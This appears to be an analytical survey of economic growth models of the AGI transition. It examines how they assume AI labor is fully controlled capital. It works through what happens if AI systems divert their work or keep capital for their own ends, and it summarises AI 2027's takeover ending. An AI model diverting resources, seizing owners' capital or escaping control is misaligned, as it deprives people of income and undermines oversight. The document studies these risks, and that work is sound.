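# AI labor treated as fully controlled capital in models of the AGI transition and explosive growth

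## What it means to treat AI labor as controlled capital

One branch of growth economics studies how an economy's output would grow if AI could do the work that people now do. Its models usually concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every work task humans can. Some authors use transformative AI (TAI) to mean nearly the same thing. AGI brings full automation, in which machines can do every task that production needs, so human labor is no longer essential. Several of these models yield explosive growth, in which world output grows roughly 30% a year, about ten times faster than in recent decades.

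In most of these models, the output goes to people even if AI does all the work, because the models count AI as capital. Like a lathe or a warehouse, it is used for its owner's benefit. This classification rests on the control premise, the assumption that AI labor does the work its human owners assign, that the owners receive the returns and can redirect or stop the AI, and that the law protects their property.

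### A small economy

An invented economy shows what the classification does. (Its numbers are illustrative and come from no source.) It has 100 workers, who supply its labor, and 800 units of capital: the machines, buildings and other equipment that people have produced and now use to produce more. A production function is the rule that turns these inputs into output. Here the rule is

Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

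where Y is yearly output, K is capital and L is labor. With 800 units of capital and 100 workers, output is 200.

The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it. One more worker adds about 1.33, and one more unit of capital adds about 0.083. Competition pushes firms to pay each input its marginal product, so workers earn 133 in total and the owners of capital earn 67, which together equal the full output of 200. The labor share, the fraction of total income that people receive as wages, is two thirds.

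Suppose people save 20% of their income and 5% of the capital wears out each year. They build 40 new units while 40 old ones wear out, so the economy doesn't grow. Saving more would raise growth only for a while, because eight times as much capital with the same 100 workers only doubles output, while the amount that wears out each year goes up eightfold.

Labor limits growth in this economy because, as Trammell and Korinek (2023) put it in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, capital accumulates with output and labor does not. How much labor limits growth depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is below one, the scarcer input holds back output. The elasticity is exactly one in the small economy, and Trammell and Korinek take it to be no higher than one today. Rich countries have kept growing because technology has made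 each worker about 2% more productive each year since the Industrial Revolution.

### When capital can work

Now suppose firms can turn two units of capital into a machine that can do everything a worker does. They keep 333 of their 800 units as ordinary equipment and turn the other 467 into 233 machine workers. With the 100 humans, that makes 333 workers using 333 units of equipment, and output rises from 200 to 333.

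From then on, every three extra units of capital add one unit of output, however much capital there already is. One unit goes into equipment and two go into a machine worker to use it. The production function is now linear, Y = K/3 + 2L/3. Economists call this AK growth, after the formula Y = AK. Output is proportional to a stock that can grow without limit, so saving alone sustains growth. The long-run growth rate is the saving rate times A (output per unit of capital), minus the depreciation rate. With A at one third, that is 1.7% a year in an economy that previously did not grow. If a machine worker takes a quarter of a unit of capital instead of two, A rises to 4/3 and the growth rate to about 22%.

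The human wage falls by half to 0.67, which is what two units of capital earn. Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* reaches the same kind of economy from a much richer model. Output becomes linear in computing power and labor, wages settle at the value of the computing power that could reproduce a person's work, and the labor share goes to zero.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, model investment as adding to the stock of workers, human or digital, at a cost of c̄ dollars for each AI system that can do one person's work. They calculate a c̄ of about $15,000 from an estimate of the human brain's computing rate and the hardware prices of the time. At that cost, growth passes 30% a year if the economy saves at least a fifth of its output, which is an ordinary saving rate. But the brain estimate is very uncertain. If each digital worker needs ten times more computation,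 which is within the range they consider, explosive growth looks unlikely at those hardware prices.

Better technology is the other source of growth, and so far people have had to produce that too. The basic equation, in Trammell and Korinek's version, is

g_A ∝ A^(−β) × L^λ

Here A is the level of technology, g_A its growth rate, L the amount of research labor, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much additional researchers help; it is below one when they duplicate each other's work or queue for the same experiments. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. This kind of growth is semi-endogenous, meaning that research drives it and each further improvement takes more research effort than the last. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of about one third for λ/β. At that value, keeping the growth rate constant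 requires eight times as many researchers each time technology doubles. In the long run, technology can then grow only a third as fast as the number of researchers, which cannot outgrow the population forever.

When AI can do research, capital replaces labor (L) in research. With λ/β at one third, Trammell and Korinek find that automating research alone would still not sustain exponential growth with a constant population. Automating production as well changes the result, and Aghion, Jones and Jones show why in the simplest case in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. Once output equals AK, the growth rate depends on A, so steady improvement in technology makes growth faster every year.

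### Where the models put human control

Each of these equations depends on control, but none has a term for it. The four parts of the control premise usually appear in different places in a model.

These models build into the production function the assumption that AI does the work a firm assigns it and nothing else. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides work into small tasks and lets a firm use capital for any task that machines can do, with one unit of capital producing one unit of the task. Aghion and colleagues use the same one-for-one rule, and the research equation treats automated researchers the same way.

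Erdil and Besiroglu discuss misalignment, a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its owners, or people in general, want. They treat it as a cap on the number of tasks that AI takes over, because firms would keep people in the jobs where they could not trust the machines. If a quarter of tasks stay with people and the elasticity of substitution is one third, their formula implies that unlimited machine input on all the other tasks raises output only eightfold. Growth would average less than 30% a year if that rise took more than about eight years. They think alignment problems are unlikely to block explosive growth. Their approach seems right for AI that owners distrust and hold back, but it leaves out AI that owners deploy and that then spends part of its time on something other than its assigned work.

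In Korinek and Suh's model, the returns go to a single representative household, which stands in for everybody and owns all the labor and capital. It rents both to firms at the going rates and "makes no interesting economic decisions". Human income equals output by construction, because wages and capital income add up to output and the household is the only one who can receive them.

*GATE* (2025), a simulation model from the research group Epoch AI, represents the power to redirect or stop AI as a set of choices made by a social planner, an imagined decision-maker who chooses every use of resources to maximize human welfare. The planner decides how much to save over time and how much to invest in computing hardware, research and other capital. *GATE* includes several frictions, including the costs of expanding the capital stock quickly and uncertainty about how much computing power automation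 will need. These affect how fast the planner's decisions take effect and how good those decisions are, but computing power still goes wherever the planner sends it.

The assumption of secure property is the easiest to miss, because it is implicit in the rate of return. Trammell and Korinek set the interest rate equal to the return on capital, since nobody would lend for less than a machine earns. Korinek's slides on monetary policy under AGI likewise give the natural interest rate as A − δ, where δ is the rate of wear. Both formulas assume that lenders can collect what they are owed. In the small economy with machine workers, capital earns 33% a year, or 28% after wear. Savers who expected to lose a tenth of their holdings every year, whether to thieves, governments or the machines, could expect only 18%, and might well save less. A few authors state the assumption openly. Korinek's slides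 limit one claim, that machine-made goods keep getting cheaper, to "aligned scenarios". *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) describes human and AI economies growing side by side, but only for as long as the AI respects human property rights.

### Output, human income and human consumption

Two numbers describe how far an economy departs from the control premise. Diversion is the use of AI capacity for something other than the work its owner intended, and d is the fraction diverted. The AI-held share, ζ (zeta), is the fraction of capital, or of the income from AI services, that AI systems control for their own ends. Growiec and colleagues use separate values of ζ for capital and AI services, and they use the same symbols for foreign ownership. In their framework, human income, excluding taxes and transfers, is wages plus the capital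 income and AI income left after subtracting each ζ share.

d and ζ can vary independently. If a company's AI systems do every job they get but also decide, for ends of their own, how to spend the profits, d is zero and ζ is high. If shareholders hold legal title to everything but a third of a data center's capacity runs jobs that nobody ordered, d is one third and ζ is zero. Owners who can redirect or stop the AI can bring either number back down. If they cannot, a small d or ζ today gives little assurance that it will stay small.

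The table below shows output and human income in the small economy from when people did all the work until capital has grown to 5,800 units. A machine worker requires two units of capital, d is zero, and people save 20% of their income throughout.

| | Output | Wages | Human income from capital | Total human income | Human consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do all the work, 800 units of capital | 200 | 133 | 67 | 200 | 160 |
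| Machine workers, 800 units, ζ = 0 | 333 | 67 | 267 | 333 | 267 |
| Machine workers, 5,800 units, ζ = 0 | 2,000 | 67 | 1,933 | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| Machine workers, 5,800 units, ζ = 95% | 2,000 | 67 | 97 | 163 | 131 |

In the bottom row, output is ten times its starting level, but people are poorer than before AI arrived. The production function and the wage are the same as in the row above, and only the ownership of capital differs. People's income falls below its starting level of 200 once ζ passes 93%. When output is only 333, that threshold is 50%, so a growing economy can leave people better off even while AI holds a large part of it, provided ζ does not grow too.

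Diversion instead affects growth through production. In the version of the economy where a machine worker costs a quarter of a unit, output grows 22% a year. If machine workers divert half their capacity, an owner needs two of them for each job, and growth drops to about 12%, assuming the diverted work adds nothing to output. If that work produces more chips and power stations, growth in total output may hardly slow, though the owners don't receive the extra output.

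Human consumption can also fall while human income rises. With output at 333 and ζ at zero, people who saved 60% of their income would consume 133, less than the 160 they had at the start. Ordinarily, people save like this to build machines now and consume more later. That works only if the owners can one day switch the machines from making more machines to making things people want, which even perfect ownership records do not guarantee.

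The definition of explosive growth has the same ambiguity. Erdil and Besiroglu require world output to exceed 130% of its highest previous level, as statistical agencies would measure it. They note that excluding what AI systems consume makes the threshold harder to reach, because the same number of people would then have to absorb all the extra goods. If AI consumption is included, an economy could grow explosively with nothing left over for people.

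Total human income also doesn't show who receives it. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, points out that redistribution caused by AGI can greatly harm welfare while the economy keeps growing. Ruan (2026) goes further in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, arguing that output may also diverge from health, agency and social trust. The distribution of income may in turn affect growth. BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) simulates "AI capital" alongside two types of households that spend different fractions of any extra income, and in one scenario productivity stalls because demand is too low to justify building more capacity.

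### Why economists make the assumption

Machines so far have been tools with owners. Jones and Tonetti introduce AI as the latest form of automation and give the example of a combine harvester, which replaces dozens of workers and whose owner sells the grain. Aghion and colleagues likewise place AI in a process at least 200 years old, so that they can use the historical record on growth and automation to constrain the model. That record helps with questions such as how much output rises when a machine takes over a task, but it does not help assess the premise that owners control AI labor, because it contains no machine that could keep its earnings.

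Economists have a large body of theory about workers who shirk or pursue their own interests. Classifying AI as capital rather than labor leaves all of that theory out of the model. Some critics doubt that the distinction between capital and labor makes sense once capital can do what labor does.

A model also has to leave things out. Epoch AI uses a planner in *GATE* to avoid making potentially arbitrary choices about the structure of AI markets. A theory of how AI systems might hold wealth would require many more such choices, with less evidence behind them. Leaving it out may also matter little over short horizons. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) covers only the period to 2030, when AI automates a growing share of cognitive work and displaced workers search for other jobs. Most people in such an economy still live on wages. In the small economy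 with 5,800 units of capital, however, wages are only 3% of output, so nearly all of people's income depends on whether they really own the capital.

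## Korinek and Suh: wages and output as AI takes over more tasks

In the small economy of 100 workers, machines became able to do all human work at once, and the wage fell by half. Automation will probably happen one task at a time instead, and wages could rise for a long time before they fall, or never fall at all. Korinek and Suh work out when each outcome occurs.

### Tasks, machines and people

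Korinek and Suh divide work into very small tasks. A US government database of occupations treats teaching economics as a single task, but they split it into tasks such as recalling a theory, preparing a slide and reading students' facial expressions. They assume that these small tasks never change and that new occupations only recombine them. Prompt engineering, for instance, is a new job that combines existing skills: deciding what you want, writing it down, reading the result and trying again. This is a strong assumption because it leaves no new tasks for displaced workers to move into.

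Next they rank the tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by how much computation a machine needs to do each one. Adding up a spreadsheet needs very little, while walking over uneven ground needs a lot, although people do it without thinking. Machines can do every task up to a certain complexity, called the automation frontier, and none beyond it. The frontier advances exponentially, as computing power has, and nobody in the model chooses its speed.

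Φ (phi) is the fraction of tasks that machines can do. If human work has no maximum complexity, Φ approaches 100% but never reaches it. If the brain's finite computing capacity sets a maximum, machines can eventually do even the most complex task, and Φ reaches 100%.

On any task that machines can do, a unit of capital does as much as a unit of labor:

y(i) = k(i) + ℓ(i) for tasks up to the frontier

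y(i) = ℓ(i) for tasks beyond it

Here y(i) is the amount of task i performed, k(i) is the capital used for it, and ℓ(i) is the labor. The model includes AI labor in k(i) and so treats it as fully controlled capital. Firms combine all the tasks into output. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ (sigma), is below one, so a shortage of any task holds back production.

Because markets in their model have no imperfections, Korinek and Suh conclude that the outcome is the best this economy can achieve for the one household that owns all its capital and labor. That conclusion also depends on the assumption that the machines are fully controlled, because if they sometimes worked toward other ends, the household would not be getting the most from its capital.

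### When labor stops being scarce

Suppose people do only the tasks that machines can't. Firms spread the capital K evenly over the automated tasks, which gives each one K/Φ. They spread the labor L over the rest, which gives each of those L/(1 − Φ). As long as an automated task gets more capital than a human task gets labor, labor is scarce and a worker earns more than a unit of capital. Output is

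Y = A × [K^((σ−1)/σ) × Φ^(1/σ) + L^((σ−1)/σ) × (1−Φ)^(1/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where A is the level of technology. As Φ rises, the capital has to cover more tasks and the labor fewer. The two amounts become equal when Φ = K/(K + L). Past that point there are too few human-only tasks to occupy everybody, so some people work alongside machines on automated tasks. Output simplifies to

Y = A(K + L)

and a worker and a unit of capital both earn A. With ten times as much capital as labor, this happens once machines can do 10/11 of all tasks, or 91%. The threshold does not depend on σ. Even if every task is nearly indispensable, labor loses its scarcity well before machines can do everything.

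Up to that threshold, automation raises the wage by making the economy more productive, which makes the remaining human work more valuable, and lowers it by crowding people into fewer tasks. The productivity effect is larger at first. In one example with ten units of capital per worker and σ at 0.2, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85%, starting near 83%. Output rises elevenfold between no automation and full automation, but the wage is the same, A, at both ends.

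### The race between automation and capital

Meanwhile the household saves and the capital stock grows, which makes labor scarcer again. The household's consumption grows at the rate

(R − ρ − δ) / η

R is what a unit of capital earns in a year, and δ (delta) is the fraction of capital that wears out each year. ρ (rho) is the household's impatience, and η (eta) measures how much the household dislikes changes in its consumption over time. Korinek and Suh set A at 0.5, ρ at 4%, δ at 10% and η at 2. After full automation R equals A, so long-run growth is (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1)/2, or 18% a year. Their formula for long-run saving implies that the household then puts 56% of output into new capital.

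Whether wages keep growing depends on how fast the human-only tasks are automated. With the same parameter values and no maximum complexity, the formulas give cutoffs of 9% and 18% a year. If machines take over less than 9% of the remaining tasks each year, faster automation raises wage growth because the economy has spare capital to use on the newly automated tasks. Between 9% and 18%, capital is the bottleneck, so wages still grow, but faster automation slows their growth. Above 18%, wages fall to A permanently.

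If task complexity has a maximum, the wage falls to A in finite time, no matter how much people save. With σ at 0.5 and unlimited capital, the wage could still be 10,000 times A when only people can do the last 1% of tasks, but it drops to A once those tasks are automated too.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. All start with machines able to do 61% of tasks and with a labor share of 66%, which puts the initial wage at about 1.40.

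| Scenario | Automation | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Grows about 2% a year | Grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task after 20 years | Growth settles at 18% a year | Rises slightly, then falls to 0.50 before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task after 5 years | Takes off sooner, with the same long-run growth | Falls to 0.50 after about 3 years |
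| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | Grows together with wages after the recovery | Falls to 0.50, then recovers from about year 9 |

Wages fall from 1.40 to 0.50, a loss of almost two thirds. In the bout scenario the fall is temporary because humans keep some tasks, perhaps for legal or cultural reasons, and capital eventually becomes abundant enough to make those tasks valuable. Output growth of 18% a year is about nine times the business-as-usual rate but short of the 30% that often defines explosive growth. All of this growth comes from capital accumulation, since A is constant in these simulations.

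### Automated research, scarce minerals and a slower frontier

Letting machines do research changes the prospects for wages. Korinek and Suh assume in this extension that σ is one, which makes bottlenecks milder. They find that growth accelerates without limit, with output reaching infinity in finite time, once

Γ > β × (1 − Φ)

Γ (gamma) is the fraction of research tasks that machines can do, and β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. This example uses a β of 3, which matches the estimate that Trammell and Korinek cite for the case where additional researchers don't get in each other's way. If machines can do 90% of production tasks, automating 30% of research tasks is enough. If they can do only the initial 61% of production tasks, even fully automating research is not enough.

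Wages rise along with output in this case, because a worker never earns less than A, and A is now growing ever faster. Labor's share of output still declines. Wages rise only if the new technology is useful to people. If AI researchers chose their own problems or kept their results to themselves, the A that multiplies human labor might hardly grow. The wage recovery therefore depends much more on control of AI than the wage collapse does.

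Scarce resources have the opposite effect. When production also needs a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, extra capital becomes less useful as it accumulates, and the household eventually stops adding to it. Labor then loses its scarcity even if there is an endless supply of tasks that machines can't do. In a business-as-usual simulation where the fixed resource earns 10% of output, wages peak after about 10 years and equal the return on capital after about 25. In the long run both settle at ρ + δ, which is 0.14 with the parameter values above, and growth stops. Korinek and Suh expect both forces to matter, but they do not combine them in one model.

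Ownership of the fixed resource is a separate question from ownership of machines. A household that lost its machines could in principle build new ones, but saving could not replace mineral deposits it lost to AI systems or to whoever directed them.

In another extension, a government slows automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. In the baseline AGI scenario, it lets automation advance freely until year 14 and then holds it back, after which wages grow exponentially instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first but eventually forgoes nearly all of what it could have produced. Society might also reserve jobs for people, and Korinek and Suh give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. Both policies require that a government, rather than an owner, can redirect or stop AI labor and keep doing so as the machines become far more productive than the people they would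 replace.

### Restrepo's long-run limit

In Korinek and Suh's model, a worker earns the same as a unit of capital once machines and people are interchangeable. *We Won't be Missed* instead ties the wage to the value of the computing power that could do the same work. Suppose the computing power needed to replace an accountant could earn $8 an hour elsewhere. An employer would not pay the accountant $20 an hour for long, because renting the computing power would be cheaper. If the accountant earned only $5, other employers would bid the wage up.

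Restrepo classifies work as bottleneck if growth would stall without it, and as supplementary otherwise. As computing power expands, the economy automates all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people, because the computing power is worth more elsewhere. People can therefore keep their jobs indefinitely while the labor share goes to zero. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026), in *Discussion*, summarize the result as a decoupling of economic growth from human labor.

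The value of computing power depends on what its controllers want to use it for. Restrepo's examples of bottleneck work, in a passage quoted by Fortune (2026), include reducing existential risks. Owners who care about human survival would pay for that work, and their demand would help set the price of computing power and therefore the wage. AI systems that held the computing power for their own ends might value different work. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, read the paper in roughly this way. They connect it to the common comparison of people with ants, and to the argument that an AGI might trade with people because its time has better uses. The wage formula could still hold in a world where AI systems control the computing power, but only if they choose to trade for human work and leave people the food, land and energy they need to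 do it.

### What happens when control is partial

The following calculations are illustrations and come from neither paper. In the interchangeable regime, Y = A(K + L), an economy with 99 units of capital and one unit of labor produces 100A. The worker earns A, so the labor share is 1%. Korinek and Suh's household, whose capital starts at 4.6 units and grows at 18% a year, would reach 99 units in about 17 years.

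If machines divert half of their work to something that adds nothing to output, output falls to 50.5A. The worker still earns A, so the labor share is about 2%. If they divert 90%, the share is about 9%. The prediction of a vanishing labor share therefore holds even if the machines are not obedient, as long as they can replace people and do at least some of the work.

Household income depends much more on who receives the returns on capital, as it did in the small economy. Under full control, the household receives all 100A. If the returns on capital go elsewhere, output is still 100A, but the household receives only its wage, A. JVI's *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), a set of slides by Korinek, proposes using "a slice of the extra Y" to compensate labor, which requires that people or their governments can obtain the extra output.

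Long-run growth falls by more than the diverted fraction. If a fraction d of machine work is lost, a unit of capital earns A(1 − d) and the growth formula becomes

(A(1 − d) − ρ − δ) / η

When d is 50%, growth drops from 18% to 5.5% a year, because depreciation and discounting subtract the same amount from a smaller return. Growth stops when d reaches 72%. If there is no limit to how complex human work can be, wages can keep growing only while machines take over less than 5.5% of the remaining tasks each year, down from 18%. In the business-as-usual scenario, machines take over 1% a year, well below that threshold.

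These figures probably overstate the effect early in a transition, when most capital is buildings and ordinary equipment that cannot divert anything. They may also overstate the fall in total output, since diverted machines might build more machines. The household would face the same 5.5% if its machines worked perfectly and another party kept half of what they earned. Total growth would then depend on how much that party reinvested.

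### From the model to scenario exercises

Policymakers now encounter results like these mainly through scenarios. A policy paper by Anthropic, the AI company, cites Korinek and Suh for the possibility that output doubles while wages collapse. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which Korinek wrote with colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, uses their paper, the *GATE* model and others to benchmark its extreme scenario.

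Korinek and colleagues present three scenarios for the United States in 2030 and attach no probabilities to them. In the modest scenario, GDP is 1.6% higher than it would have been without AI. It is 8.3% higher in the substantial scenario and 32% higher in the extreme one, where it is growing by 15.4% a year. For the extreme scenario, they assume that AI can affect half of the economy's tasks and that people use it for 60% of that work, so it performs or assists with 30% of everything workers used to do. They also assume that AI more than doubles productivity where it is used, does 90% of its work on its own, and creates no new tasks for people.

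The average wage ends up 9.7% higher than without AI. Wages in cognitive occupations, which include management, sales and office work, are 11.5% lower, and nearly 18% of those workers are unemployed. Wages in all other occupations are 34% higher. Total labor income is almost the same as without AI, so the whole increase in GDP goes to capital, whose income is 81% higher. The labor share falls from 60% to 45%.

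Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP would restore the income of cognitive workers and still leave everyone else well ahead. That result depends on AI being highly productive. In a variant that combines the AI of the substantial scenario with more automation and a capital stock that expands slowly, restoring those workers' income would take 84% of the gain in GDP.

The paper addresses who receives the returns in one sentence: "The returns accrue to capital's owners." Its list of omissions begins with catastrophic risks, followed by political economy, business cycles and financial disruptions. The main text states no assumption about whether AI systems do the work firms give them.

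The paper's numbers suggest that AI systems keeping some capital income may matter little by 2030. In the extreme scenario, they would have to keep about 45% of it before people as a whole became poorer than they would have been without AI. Diversion of the machines' work would have an effect sooner. Automation in that scenario cuts the cost of a task by 55% before wages and the cost of capital adjust, but if the machines diverted half their work, the saving would shrink to 10%. Capital also becomes more expensive and cognitive labor cheaper over the scenario, so at its 2030 prices these machines would cost more than people, and firms would return some tasks to people. Both calculations are illustrative. Growth under partial control would then be disappointing, much like growth in the milder scenarios.

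The policy discussion around these scenarios looks further ahead and relies more heavily on the premise that AI labor is fully controlled capital. NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) reports that growth in the extreme case could bring in a lot of tax revenue to support displaced workers, and quotes Anthropic's Jack Clark: "Policymakers should get ready to spend." Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* considers basic income, sovereign wealth funds and shared equity in case AI causes unprecedented unemployment. All of these require capital that citizens can own or whose income a government can tax. Trammell and Patel discuss this in detail.

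Korinek and colleagues also list *AI 2027* among the benchmarks for their extreme scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published this narrative forecast in 2025, and it has no production function. It follows a fictional AI company whose systems do more and more of its research, until the staff find evidence that the most advanced one is misaligned. In the "race" ending, the company keeps using the system, whose successors take over and eventually kill almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company stops using it and returns to models that people can monitor more easily, and humans stay in charge.

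Kokotajlo and colleagues explained in a note added in November 2025 that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI at publication, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. One story with two endings is not evidence of how likely either ending is. But AI-run industry booms in both, so a reader could not tell from growth figures alone which ending was under way. In the race ending, people lose everything by 2030, which is also the last year the Anthropic scenarios cover.

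## The GATE model: growth when a planner assigns all computing power

Automating tasks requires spending on chips and research. In *GATE*, which Epoch AI released in March 2025, the speed of automation depends on how much the economy spends on it, whereas Korinek and Suh's scenarios take that speed as given. Spending buys computing power, which automates tasks, and the extra output pays for more computing power. The name stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, where "endogenous" means that investment and automation are determined within the model. Anyone can change the model's other assumptions on a website and rerun the simulation.

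Much of the framework comes from Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy on how fast AI might take off. Davidson treated AI's abilities as a function of the computing power used to train it, adjusted for better software. His median estimate for training AGI was 10^36 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs). He also introduced the "FLOP gap", the distance between the computing power at which AI begins to matter to the economy and the computing power at which it can do everything. A small gap means that automation comes late and then very fast. *GATE* keeps this approach and adds a fuller account of saving and production. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the paper, thought it improved on earlier takeoff models in one respect, its account of how AI earnings pay for more chip factories.

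### From investment to computing power

The first of the model's three modules turns money into effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it:

C = Q × S

Q is the number of operations that the world's AI chips can perform in a year, and S is software efficiency, which starts at 1 in 2025. The economy can raise C by buying more chips, by designing better chips or by writing better software. Two research equations describe progress in design:

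g_H = θ_H × H^(−φ_H) × I_H^(λ_H)

g_S = θ_S × S^(−φ_S) × I_S^(λ_S)

H is hardware efficiency, the number of operations per year that a dollar's worth of chips can perform. I_H and I_S are research spending on hardware and software, and g_H and g_S are the growth rates of H and S. The exponent φ (phi) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra spending helps. The constants θ (theta) are set so that the equations match recent progress, about 27.5% a year for hardware and 70% for software.

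This is the semi-endogenous research equation with money in place of researchers. If spending grows steadily, efficiency grows λ/φ times as fast. Epoch AI's documentation gives a ratio of 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software. The hardware figure is Davidson's estimate from graphics chips sold between 2006 and 2022. Progress slows as efficiency nears a ceiling, which by default is 100,000 times the 2025 level for hardware and 10,000 times for software. Better software speeds up every existing chip, while better hardware designs improve only the chips bought afterwards.

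Several frictions slow the build-up of computing power. Costs rise steeply when the economy expands chip production quickly, and 30% of the chips wear out each year. Waste heat eventually caps computing at 2 × 10^38 operations a year, assuming it can use 1% of the solar energy that reaches the Earth.

The research equations measure research input in dollars, so a dollar buys the same progress whether people or AI systems do the work. If AI systems doing research spent half their time on other projects, an economist fitting these equations would see disappointing returns to research spending but not the cause.

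### From computing power to digital workers

The second module divides effective compute between training AI and running it. Training determines which tasks AI can do. The automated fraction of tasks stays at 10% until training compute reaches a threshold, then rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, reaching 100% at 10^36.5 FLOP. With the default FLOP gap, the threshold is about 10^30.6 FLOP, and each tenfold increase in training compute beyond it automates another 15% of all tasks. Running a trained system for longer on hard problems can substitute for up to a factor of about 300 in training compute.

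The rest of the computing power runs AI systems, which the model counts in "digital workers":

N_i = C_i / R_i

In *GATE*, the number of digital workers on task i is N_i = C_i/R_i, where C_i is the computing power assigned to the task and R_i is the computing power needed to match one person at it. R_i is 10^15 operations a year for the easiest task, roughly what early software needed to read printed characters, and 10^24 for the hardest, about 30 times a common estimate for the human brain. The model starts with 10^28 operations a year, enough to run ten trillion digital workers on the easiest task but only 10,000 on the hardest. Matching the world's 3.6 billion human workers at the hardest task would take 360,000 times that starting amount.

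The formula for N_i includes the first part of the control premise, that all computing power assigned to a task is used for that task. If AI systems diverted a fraction d of it, the number of digital workers would be (1 − d) × C_i / R_i. Diverting half would have the same effect as doubling R_i, and Epoch AI's range for R_i runs from a hundredth of the default to a hundred times the default. Software efficiency doubles about every 16 months at the starting rate. As an illustration, at that rate, diverting half the computing power would set the supply of digital workers back about 16 months, and diverting 90% would set it back about four and a half years. The model's early results would therefore hold even if AI systems diverted a large fraction of their computing power, provided that fraction stayed constant.

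### From tasks to output

In the third module, digital workers and people produce output together with ordinary capital:

Y = A × T^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ

T is effective labor, K is capital other than computers, and F is land and natural resources. The exponent α is 0.35. The exponent μ is zero by default, so natural resources place no limit on output. A, the general level of technology, is constant, so AI raises output only by adding labor. The model leaves out inventions such as better medicines or engines.

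Effective labor combines all the tasks:

T = [∫ T_i^((σ−1)/σ) di]^(σ/(σ−1))

T_i = L_i + N_i for tasks that AI can do

T_i = L_i for all other tasks

The integral sums over tasks, and L_i is the number of people working on task i. The default elasticity of substitution σ is about 0.61, so tasks that only people can do limit output, as in Korinek and Suh's model. Automating other tasks can still greatly increase effective labor. Suppose digital workers are unlimited and everyone moves to the tasks that AI cannot yet do. When AI can do 30% of tasks, effective labor is 2.5 times as large as in an economy where people do everything. It is almost six times as large at 50% and about 345 times as large at 90%.

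The same bottleneck limits the damage from diversion while people still do much of the work. In an economy where AI can do half the tasks and there are ten digital workers for every person, output falls by about 9% if the digital workers divert half their effort, because people are the scarce input. Once AI does all the tasks and digital workers vastly outnumber people, the same diversion cuts output by 36%. Both figures are illustrative and hold the capital stock fixed. Control therefore matters more to output as automation advances and AI systems become more capable.

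At full automation, the economy can accumulate labor as it does buildings. Growth in *GATE* then approaches AK growth, the kind of growth seen in the small economy with machine workers.

### The planner's choices

A benevolent social planner, rather than firms or investors, makes every decision in this economy on behalf of one representative household. The household discounts the future by 5% a year and gains less from each extra unit of consumption as it gets richer. Each year the planner divides output among consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital. The planner also decides how much computing power to use for training, and how much computing power and how many people to assign to each task.

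Two budgets limit these choices:

training compute + compute for all tasks ≤ C

consumption + all investment ≤ Y

The assumption that AI is fully controlled appears in the planner's choices and in these two budgets. The planner chooses C_i, the computing power that serves task i, so the model has no step between assigning a job to AI and AI doing it. The first budget has no entry for computing power that AI systems use for their own purposes or that people use to monitor them. The second has no entry for anything AI systems consume or invest for themselves. Both d and ζ are zero, and no setting on the website changes them.

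The planner in *GATE* has more control than the control premise requires. Under that premise, many owners could each direct their own machines, compete and make mistakes. *GATE* has no owners, so it has no wages, prices or interest rates. It reports results for growth, investment and average consumption, but not for inequality or the labor share. Human workers, like AI, cannot refuse tasks, since the planner assigns them just as it assigns chips.

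In a review that Epoch AI published with the paper, an economist points out that assuming a planner matters less than it seems. Apart from research spillovers, complete, competitive markets would produce the same allocation as a planner. This standard result is why economists so often work with planners. As in Korinek and Suh's model, though, it holds only if the machines do the work that people rent them for.

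Full automation in *GATE* covers every economically useful task, which must include managing a company or running a data center. But it excludes allocating computing power, which the planner does no matter how capable AI becomes. Some economists argue that under full automation, AI would make those decisions too.

The paper's list of limitations has seven headings:

- no technological progress outside AI
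- a single measure of AI progress
- no role for training data
- simplified movement of workers between jobs
- no market structure or strategic behavior
- a fixed set of tasks
- other bottlenecks, such as laws that reserve work for people

None of these is about misalignment, and the paper does not discuss it elsewhere. The closest heading is the one on strategic behavior, which covers AI companies that might withhold or rush out new capabilities, but not the behavior of the AI systems themselves.

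### What the default run produces

According to the March 2025 announcement of *GATE*, growth while automation is under way is 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year. Even with modest returns to research, the economy could build up enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

In GATE's default run, world output grows by 23% in 2027, according to *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, June 2025). Growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, and it becomes explosive, meaning above 30% a year, somewhere between 50% and 70% automation. Potlogea and Ho had expected the model to produce explosive growth, but not so far ahead of full automation.

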